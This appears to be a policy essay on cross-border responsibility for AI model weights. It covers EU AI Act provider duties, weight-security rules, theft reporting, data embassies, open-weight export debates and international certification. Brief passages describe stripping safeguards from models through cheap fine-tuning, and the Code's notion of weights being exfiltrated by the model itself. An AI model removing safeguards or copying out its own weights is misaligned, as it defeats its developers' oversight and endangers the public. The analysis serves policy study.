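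A company can place a model on the EU market without moving any weights there. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) list an API, a cloud service, a chatbot on a website and a file in a public repository among the examples. Even internal use can count, if the company needs the model to provide a product or service to others or if the use affects the rights of people in the EU. If country D, where Heron's developer sells its service, belonged to the EU, the developer in A would become a provider with its first sale in D, even though the servers are in C.

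The Commission also treats a foreign developer as a model's provider if the developer supplies the model to another company outside the EU and that company builds it into a product for European customers. If the developer has clearly excluded use in the Union, as some licences do, the company selling the product becomes the provider of the model as well.

A provider based outside the EU must appoint an authorised representative there before it places a model on the EU market. Developers of open-source models are exempt unless the model presents systemic risk. The representative checks that the provider has drawn up the technical documentation and keeps a copy for ten years. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, can deal with the representative instead of the provider. If the representative has reason to think the provider is breaking the rules, it must resign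 and tell the AI Office why. But the representative doesn't hold the weights, so it can't repair or delete the model.

The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk once its training has used more than 10^25 operations. Systemic risk means risk that comes from the most capable models and could spread widely. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing that threshold or learning that it will, which may be before training ends. It must then test the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents without undue delay, and adequately protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattack. For Heron, that last duty would let the Commission ask how a data centre in C guards a file that belongs to a company in A.

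These duties survived the *Digital Omnibus*, a package of amendments that took effect on 27 July 2026. CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force* (2026) explains that the package made the AI Office the sole supervisor of AI systems developed by the same company, or group of companies, as their underlying model. The Commission's powers to demand information, get access to models and order recalls began on 2 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). It is still unclear whether a large foreign developer would obey a recall order it disliked.

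For model weights, the Act's biggest gap is that its duties depend on a sale or other commercial supply in Europe. Suppose two laboratories in A train equally dangerous models. One sells access in D, and the other uses its model only for research at home. EU law requires the first to guard its weights and imposes no duties on the second, although a thief could do as much damage with either model's weights.

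### When a modifier becomes the provider

People often modify a model after its developer has released it, and the Act doesn't specify when they become responsible for the result. The Commission says a modifier becomes a provider if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Its working test is whether the modification used more than a third of the computation used to train the original.

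If a model was trained with 3 × 10^25 operations, a modifier must use more than a third of that, or 10^25 operations, to become a provider. As a rule of thumb, training takes six operations per weight per token. If the model uses 100 billion weights for each token, the modifier could train it on almost 17 trillion more tokens before reaching the limit.

Some modifiers won't know how much computation the developer used or be able to estimate it. For a model with systemic risk, the Commission then replaces the limit with a third of 10^25, or about 3.3 × 10^24 operations. The table applies both limits to the same model.

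| Modification | Operations used | Share of original training | Is the modifier a provider? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removing refusals with 10 million tokens | 6 × 10^18 | 0.00002% | No |
| Long further training | 5 × 10^24 | 17% | Only if the original figure is unknown and can't be estimated |
| Very long further training | 1.2 × 10^25 | 40% | Yes |

The middle row is odd, because two companies could make the same change and only the less well-informed one would become a provider. The test also seems to apply to each modifier separately. If one company adds 6 × 10^24 operations and passes the result to another, which adds the same again, the model has received 40% more training but neither company has crossed the limit.

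The first row matters more for safety. The Centre for Future Generations' *Response to the European Open Digital Ecosystem Strategy* reports that thousands of model versions with their safeguards removed are already on Hugging Face, the main public repository for models. Probably almost none of the people who made them would count as providers under the one-third test. An official could still argue that removing the safeguards from a powerful model meets the Commission's underlying standard, a significant change in the model's systemic risk. The one-third figure is "indicative", the guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

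Without a high limit, a hospital that adjusted a model to its own medical records might have to take on duties meant for frontier developers. The limit rises with the size of the original model because training a larger model on the same amount of new data takes more computation. The Commission admits that few modifications may qualify at present, but expects the number to rise.

A modifier who crosses the limit has to document only the modification. But if the original model presented systemic risk, the Commission presumes that the modified model does too, and the modifier takes on all the duties for such models, including security and incident reporting.

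### Stolen weights under the Code of Practice and SB 53

The Act requires "adequate" cybersecurity but doesn't specify what that involves. Most of the detail is in a voluntary Code of Practice that providers can follow to show they comply. A provider that doesn't sign has to show the Commission in some other way that it complies. The Future of Life Institute's English text of the *Safety & Security Chapter* treats model theft as a systemic risk that a signatory must reduce to an acceptable level.

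Each signatory decides which attackers it must be able to stop, but the list has to include insiders and capable criminals. The Code describes the outside attackers as roughly equal to ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million. These attackers already have the infrastructure for major cyberattacks but no access to the company. A foreign intelligence service could spend far more, but the Code doesn't include such services in the minimum list. Signatories must also plan for other attackers they expect, so a leading developer should arguably include intelligence services.

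For weights that the developer hasn't published, the measures include:

- a secure register of every device and location that stores the weights
- alerts when someone copies them to a device the company doesn't manage
- encryption in storage and in transit, with the weights decrypted only in temporary memory
- physical access to data centres for essential staff only

The register is the most useful of these measures for cross-border responsibility. It covers copies in all locations, so a provider that rents servers in C can't disclaim responsibility for the copy there. A signatory can use a different measure that achieves the same aim.

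A signatory doesn't have to apply the Code's security commitment to a model that is less capable than at least one model whose weights anyone can download. This makes sense if a thief could get something better for free. The exemption could become important, because every strong open release, such as Kimi K3, reduces the number of closed models that signatories must guard. It is unclear whether the exemption applies when a closed model is weaker overall than the best open one but better at, for example, designing viruses. A leak might also trigger the exemption, because the Code requires only that the weights be publicly available, whether or not the developer agreed to publish them.

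After a theft, the Code is much stricter than California's SB 53. The AI Act defines a serious incident by its results, such as a death or serious damage to property, so the loss of a file might not qualify. The Code adds serious cybersecurity breaches, including the "exfiltration" of weights, which it defines as access or transfer from secure storage by the model itself or by an unauthorised person. The signatory must send a first report within five days of learning of its model's "involvement" in the breach. The word "involvement" is a little awkward, but the definition of exfiltration clearly includes ordinary theft.

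California's SB 53 requires a report only if the theft leads to death or injury, so the report can come months after the theft. Suppose Heron's developer discovers on 3 March that someone has taken the weights. On 1 June a person dies in an attack that used the stolen copy, and the developer learns of this on 5 June. If the developer follows the Code, its first report is due by 8 March. If its only duty is under SB 53, the report is due by 20 June, or within a day if the incident poses an imminent risk of further death or serious injury.

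California's rule spares developers from reporting minor intrusions and the state's Office of Emergency Services from reading about them. But a report is most useful soon after a theft, when the thief may still have the only stolen copy. Morrison Foerster's *California enacts AI safety transparency regulation* (2025) explains that SB 53 also limits the duty to a developer's own models. A cloud company that lost a customer's weights would therefore not have to report the loss under SB 53. The office must also set up a way for the public to report critical safety incidents, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. An employee of the cloud company could use it, but the loss would still have to meet the definition of a critical safety incident.

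### Responsibility according to control

The control view holds responsible those who could have prevented the harm. Dries Buytaert, the founder of the website software Drupal, sets it out in *Responsibility follows control*. People, rather than the AI model, choose which data it can read, which tools it can use and whether a person must approve its actions. They make these choices at different stages, and each person should answer for the choices they controlled. With a closed model, one company usually makes most of them. When the weights are open, the choices may be spread over several organisations that have never had any contact, and more than one may be responsible for the same incident.

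Buytaert compares this with his own project, Drupal, which anyone can copy for free. Its developers aren't responsible when somebody uses it to run a fraudulent website. They control how they handle a security flaw, so they keep it private until a fix is ready and then tell site owners to upgrade. He wants governments to regulate AI in layers, much as they regulate driving. The manufacturer certifies the car, the driver passes a test, and in many US states a bar can be liable for serving someone who is visibly drunk and later causes harm.

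Buytaert would block a release only as a last resort. He would require clear evidence that publishing the weights would make catastrophic harm much easier than existing tools do, and that a ban would meaningfully reduce the danger instead of moving the release to another country. As of July 2026, he had seen no public evidence that any open model had reached that point, though he expected one eventually would.

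Applied to a model like Heron, the view gives each party a different task. The table compares those tasks with the AI Act.

| Role | What it controls | What it could answer for | Position under the AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Training, testing and the decision to release | Dangerous abilities it should have found; security before release | Provider |
| Repository | The download page, file checks and access limits | Accurate information about a file's origin; removing files it knows to be stolen | Not the provider merely because it stores another company's upload |
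| Host | The machines on which a copy runs | Physical security; stopping a copy after a valid order | No separate role for renting out machines |
| Modifier | Changes to the weights | Abilities it adds and safeguards it removes | Provider if the change is significant |
| Deployer | How an organisation uses the system | Permissions, human approval and misuse | Duties as a user of an AI system |

The two views differ most on hosts. A host may be the only party that can switch a copy off within minutes, yet the Act's list of responsible parties does not include companies that only rent out computers. The market view leaves hosts out because they sell computing power, not a model.

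Control is often divided, though. Heron's host in C can cut the power, but if the developer encrypts the weights, the host can't read or change them. The developer can change the model but can't stop an engineer in C from removing a hard drive. The customer in D decides what to ask the model but has no access to the weights. A law that made "the controller" responsible would have to specify which kind of control it meant for each duty, or each of the three companies could plausibly claim that another was responsible.

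Ending responsibility when control ends would also give developers an incentive to publish the weights, since doing so would reduce their duties. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) already adjusts some duties according to control. It bans AI systems that produce sexual images of real people without consent, unless the provider has taken reasonable steps to prevent this output. Under its recitals, providers that keep "effective control", for instance through a website, may have to follow up cases of misuse. What they must do to correct misuse depends partly on how they released the system, including whether it is open-source.

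A developer controls the decision to publish its model, and Buytaert counts release among the choices for which a developer should answer, though it would be unreasonable to demand that the developer monitor copies it can't see. The control view therefore works only if it considers who had control when each decision was made, not just who has the file today. The Commission uses control more narrowly in its guidelines. When a customer adjusts a model through an API, it treats control over the weights as an important factor in deciding whether the customer or the original provider made the modification.

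### Data embassies

Both views usually assume that a state can apply its own law to servers on its territory. An agreement can change this by creating a data embassy, a data centre in one country that operates under the law and control of an outside party, usually a foreign state. Reed Smith's *A new framework for data embassies* traces the idea to a 2017 agreement between Estonia and Luxembourg.

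Saudi Arabia has proposed a wider version. In April 2025 its communications regulator published a draft Global AI Hub Law. According to Clyde & Co's *Saudi Arabia releases a draft Global AI Hub Law redefining digital jurisdiction* (2025), the law would let a data centre in Saudi Arabia host a foreign entity's data, software and services under a foreign country's laws. DGA Group's *Saudi Arabia introduces a draft Global AI Hub Law* (2025) describes three types of hub. The simplest is a private hub, which only the "guest country" would operate.

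The consultation on Saudi Arabia's draft law closed on 14 May 2025, and the law would take effect 60 days after official publication. In *Saudi Arabia Pioneers Data Embassies as First G20 Nation*, Introl expected the final text in early 2026. The draft was still under review in June 2026, according to Across Africa News' *The Data Sovereignty Paradox* (2026), and there is no clear sign that Saudi Arabia has adopted it since.

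A data embassy could place a copy of the weights under the law of a country other than the one where it is stored. If A and C signed such an agreement, Heron's copy in C could fall under A's law, and A's courts could order the operator to delete the file without asking a court in C for help. This might make A more willing to let its companies store advanced models abroad. Computer Weekly reported a similar argument about chips. Before Nvidia's first large Saudi deal in May 2025, analysts and industry insiders suggested that embassy status could help the kingdom obtain chips that US export controls kept out.

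But the data centre would still be in C, which would supply its electricity and police the streets outside. If relations broke down, C could break its promise and seize the machines, and it would then have the weights even though A had a strong legal claim. The agreement also wouldn't settle whether sending the file to C is an export. Under China's draft catalogue, for example, it would be one even if a Chinese company owned the server. And if the firm sold Heron's service in D, the EU's rules would apply whichever law governed the data centre.

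A host state also has to trust the guest country. If the guest has no law on the security of weights, the host may have given up its authority over a dangerous file and got nothing in return. C could avoid this by writing minimum security rules into the agreement and keeping a right to inspect.

### Who answers for a stolen copy

Suppose thieves copy Heron from the servers in C and take the file to country F. A company there renames the model and uses it to run a chatbot, which it sells to customers in D, the EU member.

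The company in F is the provider of the chatbot, because it developed the chatbot and sells it under its own name. The provider of the model inside is harder to identify. The company in F didn't develop Heron or have it developed, and modifying the model would make the company a provider only if the changes were significant. Heron's developer is a provider because it sells its own service in D, but it never supplied this copy to anyone in F.

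If the developer had never sold Heron in the EU, the model might have no provider, because no company would have both developed it and placed it on the market there. The Commission's rule for models whose developers exclude the EU would make the chatbot's seller responsible, but the Commission wrote it for cases where the developer had supplied the model to the seller. No court has yet extended the rule to theft, though one might well do so, since the Commission's stated aim is that all general-purpose models used in the Union comply with the Act.

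US export law has a similar problem. It defines the exporter as the person in the United States with authority to "determine and control" the sending of an item abroad. Just Security applies this definition to developers of closed models, which decide who gets access to their services. But a thief in another country is outside the United States and has no authority to send the weights, and the developer didn't decide to send them. Other laws punish the theft, but it isn't obvious who a licensing rule would apply to.

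A state can impose duties on a thief without the thief's consent, as criminal law does, but it is hard to make the thief perform them. Nobody who has stolen a model will appoint an authorised representative or send the AI Office a risk assessment. The market view still works to some extent against the company in F, because the company wants paying customers. D's authorities can block its website and act against any payment firms and app stores in D that serve it. A criminal gang or spy agency that uses the copy privately has no customers to lose. The Act also excludes AI systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes.

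Under the control view, whoever holds the copy in F is responsible for it. But F would have to enforce that, and it won't if the holder is its own intelligence service. The view is more useful against companies that deal with the thief, perhaps without knowing about the theft. A law could require a cloud host or a buyer to stop running a copy, preserve its records and tell the authorities once it has good reason to think the weights are stolen. This would be easier to enforce because such companies have offices and bank accounts. But they might truthfully say that they couldn't recognise the stolen weights, particularly if someone had trained them further.

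Because the thief is so hard to reach, there is a good case for leaving a duty of care with the party that lost the copy. That party could have prevented the theft, and it is usually easy to find. It also tends to spend too little on security if it bears only its own losses. In an invented example, better security costs $20 million a year and cuts the yearly chance of theft from 5% to 1%. A theft would cost the developer $200 million and everyone else $1 billion:

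- Benefit to the developer: 4% × $200 million = $8 million a year
- Benefit to everyone, including the developer: 4% × $1.2 billion = $48 million a year

A developer that considered only its own losses would refuse to spend the $20 million, although the spending would be worth more than twice that amount to society. If it had to pay for harm to others when its security was careless, it would have a reason to spend the money.

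This duty fits the control view, provided that responsibility depends on who had control at the time of the theft. But the duty needs limits. A developer that took every reasonable precaution and still lost its weights to a powerful state hasn't been careless, and making it pay for every later crime could bankrupt it for something it couldn't stop. Victims would also have to show that the stolen copy caused their loss, which may be difficult because the attacker might have used another model. The Commission's guidelines don't address this because they expressly exclude liability law. A narrower duty to keep the weights reasonably secure, report a theft quickly and help the authorities look for the copies would be easier to enforce.

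In Heron's case, the developer in A and the host in C may both be responsible for losing the copy, because the developer chose the host and the host failed to guard its building. The Code makes the provider keep track of copies at every location, which gives it a reason to choose hosts carefully and to sign contracts that require a careless host to compensate it. A direct duty on the host would help where that contract is weak or the developer has gone out of business.

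Heavy penalties could also lead companies to hide thefts. To reduce that risk, the Code states that reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing. Legislators could go further by lowering the penalty for companies that report a theft within days and keeping the full penalty for those that conceal it.

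## Leaving published weights free to circulate

Duties on the developer, the seller or the holder depend on somebody knowing where the copies are, and nobody knows that after a developer publishes its weights. Some people therefore argue that nobody should need a state's permission to send published weights across a border, and that the law should punish harmful uses instead.

Their case is partly practical. Suppose Heron's developer publishes the weights and 50,000 people in 90 countries download them in the first week. If A then required a licence to pass the file on, it would have to enforce the rule against people it can't identify, most of them outside its courts' jurisdiction.

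They also argue that restrictions drive users to foreign or unsupervised sources, and that keeping a copy on their own machines protects users if a foreign government tries to cut off access.

### Protection against a cut-off

The best example of a cut-off is Anthropic's switching off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026 because of the letter. At the G7 summit that month, the French president, Emmanuel Macron, warned that if the United States could switch off American AI overnight, this would damage both the economies that build on it and the American companies that sell it. National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models* reports the warning and describes the leading Chinese models as having no American off switch but carrying risks of their own.

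A Canadian hospital that ran an open model on its own servers would have noticed nothing on 12 June, but it would have been using a somewhat weaker model. The US standards agency NIST judged GLM-5.2, an open model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in mid-June, to be about as good overall as an American model from six months earlier. That gap may not matter much for summarising patient records, but it matters more to a security team whose attackers have the newest models.

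Running a local copy also takes hardware. In *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026), Gomes cites research that found public cloud data centres in only 39 countries, 30 of which offered the specialised chips that AI models normally run on. People elsewhere can download smaller models that run on ordinary servers, and Gomes considers this one of the few ways poorer countries can control their own AI. But the right to download a model like Kimi K3 gives little independence to a country that can't buy the chips to run it.

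A local copy doesn't entitle the user to the next version either. If China stopped its developers from publishing new models, existing copies would keep working but would gradually fall behind. The copy may also have faults its holder can't find. Manhattan Institute's *New Policy Memo* says independent tests found Chinese models such as Qwen and DeepSeek easier to jailbreak (prompt into ignoring their safeguards) and hijack than American ones.

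### The industry letter and Anthropic's reply

In August 2025 the White House's science and technology director, Michael Kratsios, suggested that the United States opposed export controls on open-weight models, according to Export Compliance Daily's *White House Official* (2025). Less than a year later, parts of the administration were considering restrictions on Chinese open-weight models. Kimi K3 had nearly matched the best American models, and officials accused Chinese developers of building their models by distillation.

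The industry responded on 24 July 2026 with an open letter, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). It began with 77 signatories, according to PPC Land. Willison (2026) put the number at 235 by 2 August in *Open letters about AI development*, and the published list now has about 270. The signatories include Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI, which signed late, as well as Mistral, Hugging Face, Mozilla and the Linux Foundation. Anthropic did not sign.

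The signatories say open weights let start-ups and universities build on advanced models without paying frontier prices, increase competition, and free customers from dependence on one supplier. They accept that developers lose control of a model once they release it and that modified versions are hard to trace, but they argue that defenders need models as capable as the attackers' and that outsiders can find and fix faults in a model they can inspect. They also warn that if everyone relies on a few closed models, the failure of one could do widespread damage.

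The letter relies almost entirely on argument, with no figures and no citations to studies of AI models. Its main evidence is the history of open-source software, which supports much of the internet. The comparison is helpful for competition and cost but weaker for safety, because a programmer who finds a flaw in open-source code can usually correct the faulty line, but nobody can yet identify a dangerous ability in a model with two trillion weights and remove it with confidence.

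In *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available*, Forlini (2026) asks whether the companies' support is genuine. Many of them have an obvious commercial interest. Nvidia sells the chips that run open models, cloud companies rent them out, and software firms save money by using them. Google and OpenAI also signed, even though they sell access to closed models that compete with free ones.

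Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) describes accusations that Anthropic wanted to protect its closed models from competition. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in reply on 27 July that the company had never advocated a ban on open weights, and he called open models without dangerous capabilities "a public good".

His main fear is that an authoritarian government will build more powerful models than the United States has and use them for military superiority or repression. Such a government could keep its best model secret, so a rule on published weights wouldn't affect it. He also worries about cyberattacks, biological attacks and models that don't behave as their developers intend. He thinks open weights may increase these risks, since nobody can monitor or withdraw them. But he argues that banning American businesses from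 using them would not help, because the attackers are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses.

Amodei proposes three other measures:

- keeping advanced chips and chipmaking equipment out of China
- acting against distillation on an industrial scale
- requiring safety tests for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed, before release

Techdirt's *Anthropic Says It's Against A Ban On Open Weight Models* (2026) accuses the company in its headline of wanting to ban everything that makes such models good. The accusation is partly fair in the case of Chinese developers, who would find it harder to build strong open models with fewer chips and no distillation. But a testing rule would also bind Anthropic if it covered closed models.

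Amodei's reply is also mostly argument, with no measurements of how much distillation or smuggled chips have helped Chinese developers. His strongest disagreement with the signatories is about whether wide access helps defenders more than attackers. He fears that a capable model could quickly help someone make a dangerous virus, while a vaccine takes years to develop and distribute. In software, a defender can sometimes install a fix within hours, so both sides could be right about different dangers. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026), a survey of technical safeguards, treats the extra risk of open models over closed ones as an unsettled question.

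Officials later discussed a milder measure than a ban. Freedom Bunker's *It'll Mean That You're Not Retarded* (2026) relays a November Reuters report that the Treasury and the White House science office had considered making US companies disclose their use of Chinese models. They had not adopted the idea. Two members of Congress had already contacted several companies about their use of these models, including DoorDash, one of the letter's signatories.

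### Whether restrictions move the risk elsewhere

Gomes argues that if a government restricts access and offers no supervised alternative, users will turn to informal channels, foreign clouds and providers outside Western rules. Officials would then see less of what people do with AI, and the danger might be no smaller, though he doesn't claim that open weights are safe. A Tech Policy Press article on export controls similarly predicts that broad restrictions may push activity into other jurisdictions and make it harder to see where models go.

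The effect of a ban on misuse depends on which users switch to other models. In an invented example, 1,000 companies use an open Chinese model through American hosts that check for misuse. After a ban, 800 switch to American models, 150 go to a host abroad and 50 run the weights in secret. The number of companies using the banned model has fallen by 80%, but if the only three dangerous users are among the 50, the ban has removed the checks on the people the government wanted to watch.

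Gomes supports the prediction with evidence from related fields:

| Evidence Gomes cites | What it shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| US prosecutors broke up a network that smuggled at least $160 million of Nvidia chips between October 2024 and May 2025 | Some buyers evade controls on hardware | Whether users evade controls on weights, and how many buyers the controls stopped |
| In a 2025 Gartner survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders, 69% knew or suspected that staff used prohibited public AI tools | Workplace bans don't stop all use | Whether a national ban would have the same effect |
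| Hugging Face hosted more than two million public models by 2025 | Enforcement would have to cover a huge number of files | Whether restrictions caused any of the growth |

None of these measures what happens when a government restricts published weights. The smuggling case comes closest because it involves export controls. It proves that evasion occurs, but a control that some people evade can still reduce the total amount that gets through. The survey concerns employees who use a public chatbot against company policy, which takes less effort and carries less risk than breaking export law. Displacement is plausible, but there is little evidence of how large it would be.

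Market data can't establish whether users want models that no American official can switch off. According to the National Law Review article, Chinese models processed roughly 61% of the text going through OpenRouter in mid-2026. That fits the idea, but the Chinese models are also cheap, and OpenRouter's customers may care more about price than most users do.

The Diffusion Rule restricted closed weights but exempted published ones. As a side effect, countries that disliked US controls on models trained with US chips had a reason to favour open models. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework* calls open release a possible "escape hatch" from the rule.

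Gomes also argues that restricting open weights misses part of the problem, because people can remove safeguards from closed models too. In experiments he cites, researchers used OpenAI's own customisation service to weaken a model's safety training with ten harmful examples, for less than $0.20. This is good evidence that closed weights don't guarantee safety. But OpenAI could block the altered model or close the service, which the developer of an open model can't do.

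His own remedy is to leave weights widely available and build controls into the chips that run them. That would take years, since chips without the controls would stay in use. It also hardly supports having no controls.

### Khawam's chokepoints

Joe Khawam, a former State Department lawyer, agrees that developers lose control of published weights. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can still work, but only at the right chokepoints, where many users depend on a few suppliers. Dog Shirt Daily's *Off to Cause a Kerfuffle* summarises the article and gives two chokepoints: the supply of computing power, and services that help users customise models. Khawam expects open models to remain widely available whatever the United States does, and sees legal and practical obstacles to controlling the weights themselves.

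Governments can control chips in ways they can't control files, because chips are physical objects made by a small number of companies. Running K3 for millions of customers, or as a large team of automated hackers, takes thousands of chips, so chip controls can limit how much someone can do with a copy. They do little to stop a small group that needs only one server, or anyone running a compressed model on an ordinary computer.

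**Customisation services.** A company that wants an open model to do specialised work often pays another firm to train it further, and such a firm has staff, customers and a bank account. A state could require it to check its clients or refuse certain work. This would be most useful against projects that need rare expertise. Removing refusals is much easier. The example in the previous section used about 6 × 10^18 operations, and a chip that manages 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second would take:

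- 6 × 10^18 ÷ (4 × 10^14) = 15,000 seconds, or a little over four hours

A very large model wouldn't fit on one chip, but the total work would be the same. Nobody needs to hire a specialist firm for that, so this chokepoint seems better suited to slowing a foreign weapons programme than to stopping a skilled criminal.

Khawam's approach lets the weights circulate freely and controls scarce things around them, such as chips. It fits the practical argument for open weights well but does less for users who want independence. A hospital with a local copy no longer depends on an American model company, but it might still need American permission to buy the chips.

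### Whether weights are protected speech

In the United States, requiring a licence to publish weights might also breach the First Amendment, which protects freedom of speech. The closest precedent concerns encryption. In the 1990s the government treated strong encryption software as a weapon, and Daniel Bernstein, a student at Berkeley, needed a licence to publish a program he had written. SAN's *The US has classified code as weapons before* recounts how a federal judge ruled that code was speech. An appeals panel found the publishing restrictions unconstitutional in 1999, but the court withdrew that opinion for a rehearing and never issued a final ruling, because the government had loosened its rules. Courts have treated code as speech only in narrow circumstances.

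Weights are a harder case than Bernstein's program because no one can learn an idea by reading them, as programmers can with source code. But researchers publish weights to share their results, and a model's output is often text that the law would protect if a person had written it.

A court might decide that publishing weights is conduct with an element of expression. *United States v. O'Brien*, a case about a man who burned his draft card, set the test for restrictions on such conduct. FIRE's *What can burning a draft card teach us about agentic AI?* explains that a restriction must be within the government's power, serve an important interest unrelated to suppressing expression, and limit speech no more than that interest requires. A rule against models that can design a virus would have a good chance of passing this test, but a rule against Chinese models because their output repeats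 Beijing's views probably wouldn't, since it would target the views expressed.

Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights are speech, but wants any licensing system to include First Amendment protections. According to Dog Shirt Daily's *A Great Molasses Flood Update*, he reasons that export control is the only realistic tool at present, and that it lets the government restrict models with few checks. He finds both possible outcomes of a court challenge to its use unappealing, because the government might lose and be unable to regulate the release of weights at all in the near term, or win and leave officials with broad power over what people can publish.

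In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a film censorship case, the Supreme Court set the usual safeguards for systems that license speech. Officials must decide within a short, fixed time. If they refuse permission, the government must go to court promptly and prove that the restriction is lawful. If these safeguards applied to weights, BIS might have 30 days to review a model against published criteria, and would then have to approve the release or ask a judge to stop it. The June letter to Anthropic, which concerned hosted models and not publication, had neither published criteria nor a deadline.

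Such safeguards would prevent officials from blocking a release by doing nothing. They also carry a risk that film censorship did not. If officials miss the deadline because the tests are difficult, the developer may publish a dangerous model, and the government can't recall the copies even if it later wins in court. Judges could reduce this risk by extending the deadline for a specific test, as long as the government has to justify each extension.

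### Release in stages

Between free publication and a ban is the option of releasing a model in stages according to its tested risk. Özcan and colleagues propose tiers in which a developer shares more capable models only under the right conditions, and withholds or restricts access where there is a credible threat of misuse. For Heron, the process might run as follows:

1. The developer tests the model privately, both with its safeguards and after trying to remove them.
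2. It offers remote access for several months and watches for misuse.
3. It gives the weights to a few vetted researchers and hosts, under contracts that forbid onward transfer.
4. If the results stay within agreed limits, it publishes the weights.

The developer can still turn back at each of the first three steps, although the third creates some risk of a leak. Testing without safeguards is essential because a model that refuses to help with a weapon may agree to help after a few hours of further training. The *International AI Safety Report* puts leading closed models less than a year ahead of open ones, so a review of three or four months would take up a good part of that lead. Developers would therefore object to a long review, especially if their foreign competitors faced none.

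The limits are the hardest part to set. Buytaert's comparison with existing tools would avoid pointless refusals, but it can let small increases in risk add up. Suppose the best open model gives a certain attack a 1% chance of success, and each new release raises the chance by half a percentage point. If the rule allows any increase below one point, every release passes, and after eight releases the chance is 5%. A regulator could prevent this by also measuring each model against a fixed baseline, such as what the same attacker could do without AI.

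Testing requirements have support from people with different aims. Amodei would exempt less capable models, including those from start-ups and universities, but admits that tests would have to be global to be effective. The Manhattan Institute's proposal is meant to produce more open releases. American developers would get protection from competition law so they could cooperate against theft and distillation. In return they would have to publish competitive open models on a predictable schedule, after independent testing. The schedule could put pressure on the testers, though, and Congress would need to make clear that developers don't have to release a model on time if it fails.

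### What the developer still owes after publication

One answer is that the developer has no further responsibility for what others do with the file. David Friedberg, an investor and podcast host whom Freedom Bunker quotes, would punish people for what they do with software rather than restrict the software itself. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) argues that the firms providing access to models are often in the best position to act. A company that hosts K3 can see a customer's suspicious requests and close the account, while Moonshot can't see what happens on someone else's server. Endless liability might also stop universities and small companies from publishing even harmless models.

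This answer works well for hosted copies but badly for private ones. If a criminal runs the weights at home, no host sees the requests, and punishment can come only after the harm.

MacCarthy, by contrast, writes in Tech Policy Press that banning open models is a terrible idea, but he sees no reason to exempt them from requirements to reduce risk, because even their ordinary use carries significant and foreseeable dangers. He argues that developers should have to reduce those dangers to an acceptable level whether or not they publish the weights.

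The two answers differ most when the developer knew of a danger before release. Suppose tests show that Heron can write attacks on water systems, the developer publishes it anyway, and a criminal uses it for such an attack two years later. Under the first answer, only the criminal is responsible, while under MacCarthy's the developer would have failed in its duty before anyone downloaded the model. His position is stronger here, and the control view supports it, because the developer had the test results when it chose to publish.

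After publication, a developer can also keep a contact point for fault reports, warn known hosts, take down its own download page and publish a repaired version, all without controlling any copies. A host could install the repair within days, though a private user might never hear of it.

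## Sharing responsibility by international agreement

A developer that publishes a repaired version of its model depends on hosts in many countries to install it, and no government can order them all to. Supporters of an international agreement therefore argue that no state can be responsible alone for a file that could be anywhere, and that states should agree in advance who is responsible when the developer trains the model, when a copy crosses a border, while a host stores it and after somebody loses it.

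An international agreement could remove the gaps and overlaps between national laws. In Heron's case, the states could agree that A tests the model, C guards the copy in its data centre, D supervises the seller and F helps shut down a stolen copy. An agreement could also stop states from competing to have the weakest rules. If A requires a three-month review and F doesn't, developers have a reason to move to F, and A has a reason to shorten its review.

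### Certifying states instead of companies

Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023), in *International Governance of Civilian AI*, proposed an International AI Organization (IAIO) that would certify states, not companies. They modelled it on the bodies that oversee civil aviation, shipping and money laundering. It would work roughly as follows:

1. States agree on minimum standards for AI that could threaten public safety and write them into their own laws.
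2. The IAIO checks each state's oversight. According to GovAI's *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI*, a state could fail because its rules are too lax or because it doesn't enforce them.
3. Certified states ban imports of goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified states. They can also stop exporting specialised chips to those states.
4. After some years, a state has to enforce these trade restrictions to keep its own certificate.

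Enforcement of sanctions tends to fade because each government would like the others to bear the cost of cutting off trade. The last step addresses this by making enforcement a condition of certification, so a government that keeps trading with a failing state risks losing its own access to every other member's market.

Domestic regulators would still deal with the developers, which matters for the security of weights because an international inspectorate with access to several leading laboratories would attract spies. Trager and colleagues warn that some states may try to use monitoring to obtain other countries' technology. A state without a capable regulator could ask the IAIO to monitor its firms.

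Certification doesn't by itself settle who answers for a particular copy. The proposal leaves the standards to later negotiation, so states would have to add rules on guarding weights and on responsibility after an export. If C then let its data centres neglect security, it could lose its certificate. But withdrawing a certificate would probably take months, while a thief with a fast connection can copy a two-terabyte file in about half an hour. Losing the certificate would also punish all of C's exporters for what might be one host's carelessness.

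### The incentives of a state that stays outside

A state that refuses to join can attract developers who dislike reviews, but it loses trade. In an invented example, lax rules bring F an extra $2 billion a year, and its exports that involve AI earn $5 billion a year in profit. Whether F joins depends on how much of that trade the members control:

- Members account for 20% of the profit: F would lose $1 billion and stays out.
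- Members account for 60% of the profit: F would lose $3 billion and joins.

The break-even point is 40%, so a small group of members would put little pressure on F. Trager and colleagues accept that the system may have to start with a few states and expand. Refusing to sell chips to outsiders adds pressure, even on a state that exports very little.

The import ban would be hard to apply. A customs officer can recognise a chip but can't tell whether an engineer in F used an uncertified model to design a pump. The ban would work best against products that companies openly sell as AI. It would hardly affect an intelligence service that runs a stolen copy in secret, unless other states could prove that F's government was involved and were willing to withdraw its certificate.

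### Handing over nuclear material

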